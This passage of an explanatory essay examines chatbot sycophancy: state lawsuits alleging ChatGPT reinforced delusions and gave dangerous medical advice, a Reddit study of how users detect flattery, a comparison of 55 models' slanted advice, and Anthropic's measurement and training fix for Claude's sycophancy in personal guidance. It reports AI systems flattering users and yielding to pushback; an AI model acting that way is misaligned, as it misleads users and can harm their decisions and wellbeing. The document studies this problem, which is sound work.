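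Eight more states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). If the allegations are true, agreeableness early in a relationship makes later falsehoods more harmful, much as a hostile adviser in Sobel's model builds credibility before exploiting it. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026).

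States can also demand evidence that users don't have. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) describes a joint investigation in which states asked OpenAI in June 2026 for records on sycophancy and on how it keeps users engaged. Internal test results like those for HH could show whether a company knew that flattery was increasing use. OpenAI told Bloomberg Law that it was cooperating (*OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026).

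However, legal consequences come late. Florida sued 13 months after the April update and more than three months after OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so no penalty could lower the reward of the model that had flattered users.

The lawsuits cover only part of the deception relevant here. They concentrate on deaths, violence and harm to children, for which there are often chat logs and an identifiable victim. Someone ChatGPT wrongly reassured about a quarrel has no comparable case. Florida also accuses OpenAI of deceiving customers in its advertising, for example by promoting ChatGPT for complex tasks without mentioning that it makes mistakes. OpenAI could correct those advertisements without making the model more honest.

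Large penalties are possible. Levy reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay $18 billion to settle states' claims about teenagers' addiction to social media. That is about 2 percent of OpenAI's value, which is more than $850 billion according to Florida's complaint. The threat of such penalties may already be changing products. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, the month after the Raine family sued, and a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026. Both address harms named in the lawsuits rather than sycophancy toward adults.

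Companion apps face similar pressure. Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) reports that Kentucky sued the maker of Character.AI in January 2026 for allegedly leading children to harm themselves. A month earlier, 42 attorneys general had urged more than a dozen technology companies to strengthen their safeguards against sycophancy and delusional answers.

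### Why growth proves little

ChatGPT kept growing throughout these events. OpenAI reported 500 million weekly users at the time of the April 2025 update and 1.2 billion in September 2026. These totals don't show whether sycophancy slowed that growth or whether correcting it helped.

ChatGPT's user total grew by about 5.3 percent a month over 17 months. If sycophancy drove away an extra 0.1 percent of users each month, growth without it would have been about 5.4 percent, and ChatGPT would have ended up with about 20 million more users. That is a large loss, but no one could detect it in the totals, because better models, new features and the spread of AI were changing them at the same time.

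The totals also combine several versions of ChatGPT, some more sycophantic than others, and count new users together with those who stayed. Isolating the effect of sycophancy would take a long holdout experiment.

ChatGPT's growth rules out the extreme case in Klein and Leffler's model, in which every customer leaves a firm after it cheats one of them. Millions of people could read about ChatGPT's flattery in the news, and its audience still more than doubled. Most users evidently either did not see the episode as cheating or did not consider it reason enough to leave.

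### What users do when they notice

Some users notice sycophancy and talk about it. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) searched a large ChatGPT forum on Reddit using 73 terms related to sycophancy. They collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025, then used word lists to estimate how common various subjects were.

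| Subject | Approximate share of discussions |
|---|---|
| Positive feelings about sycophancy or related behavior | 9.96% |
| Negative feelings about it | 9.46% |
| Instructions that make ChatGPT less sycophantic | 7.97% |
| Addiction | 1.4% |
| Loss of trust | 1.29% |

The last figure, 1.29 percent, is a share of discussions on one forum, not the share of users who lost trust. Word lists miss people who express lost trust in other words, and people who left ChatGPT probably stopped posting on the forum. The period includes the protests over GPT-4o, which may have increased the number of positive comments.

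Even so, people discussed ways to fix the chatbot about six times as often as they discussed losing trust in it. Some told ChatGPT to challenge their reasoning, and others learned to skip the compliments. These users had noticed the sycophancy but kept using the chatbot. If their instructions worked, they stopped seeing the default behavior, so their later ratings could no longer count against it.

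The posts also describe how people detected it. Some proposed business ideas they knew were bad, and ChatGPT endorsed them. Others asked the same question in different ways, or compared the answers with another chatbot's. Most of these methods require users to already know the answer or suspect a problem. One person learned only later that ChatGPT's praise for a project was probably empty, and then lost all motivation to continue.

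A few users did what the long-horizon argument predicts. One switched to Grok, a rival chatbot, because it was more willing to criticize, and another stopped having personal conversations with AI. The study doesn't estimate how common either response was.

### Whether rivals offer an honest alternative

Leaving a sycophantic chatbot helps only if a more honest one is available. Schwardmann and John Conlon compared the chatbot from their experiment on decisions with 54 other models from eight companies. They sent each model 60 standard messages in which a user described a decision and said which way they were leaning, then counted the arguments for and against that choice. Every model gave more arguments for the user's preferred choice than against it.

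The researchers found no clear sign that models are becoming more sycophantic. Sycophancy has risen slightly since 2024, but the rise could easily be due to chance. At that rate, models would take about ten years to become as sycophantic as the version the researchers had deliberately made more flattering.

There was no clear downward trend either, although the period included the public reaction to GPT-4o. Competition and bad publicity had apparently not produced a leading model that weighed both sides equally. But the comparison covers only first replies to standard decisions, so it could miss improvements in long or emotional conversations.

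In the experiment, participants rated the more flattering version 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though the second difference was only marginally significant. Schwardmann and Conlon suggest that companies may already provide about as much validation as users want. If so, a company that maximized return visits would have no reason to add flattery or to remove the existing amount. This resembles the reputation models in which a patient party is honest just often enough to keep its audience.

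The ordinary chatbot gave slanted advice but still moderated people's choices, narrowing the gap by 0.22 standard deviations between those who leaned in opposite directions. It also made people's answers more accurate on questions that had a correct answer. Apparently people found something they hadn't considered in the opposing arguments, even though those were a minority.

This is reassuring about the harm sycophancy does in ordinary decisions. It also helps explain why people who recognize sycophancy keep using chatbots. If slanted advice is better than none, and every rival's advice has a similar slant, a sensible user may stay, even though they would do better with an honest adviser.

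Participants also clearly preferred GPT-5.2 to the older GPT-4o and were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want it again. This difference was several times the effect of the added flattery. A company can therefore make a model more attractive by making it more capable, and such gains could hide a small loss of appeal from making it more honest.

### Sycophancy in personal guidance

The 60 standard messages included few of the personal questions on which flattery seems most attractive. Anthropic studied such questions in real use for *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). It sampled a million conversations with Claude from March and April of that year and identified about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automated grader then judged whether Claude had been willing to disagree, held its position under pressure and kept its praise in proportion.

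Claude was sycophantic in 9 percent of these conversations. The rate was 25 percent for relationships and 38 percent for spirituality, subjects on which users can rarely find out whether the advice was right. Because relationship questions are common, they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic conversations. In typical examples, Claude agreed that a partner was at fault after hearing only one side, or helped someone read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

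Claude was sycophantic in 18 percent of conversations in which users pushed back, compared with 9 percent of the others. A user who objects to an unwelcome answer may therefore get a more agreeable one and be satisfied with it.

Anthropic responded by changing Claude's training. It wrote artificial conversations that imitated the ways people push back, had Claude produce two answers to each, and had another copy of Claude grade them against Claude's constitution. It then tested its new models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved on other subjects.

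Anthropic changed many other things between the two models, so it can't say how much of the improvement came from this training. The method doesn't depend on users detecting the flattery. But Anthropic doesn't report whether people came back more or less often to the less sycophantic model, so its results don't show whether the added honesty drove away any users.
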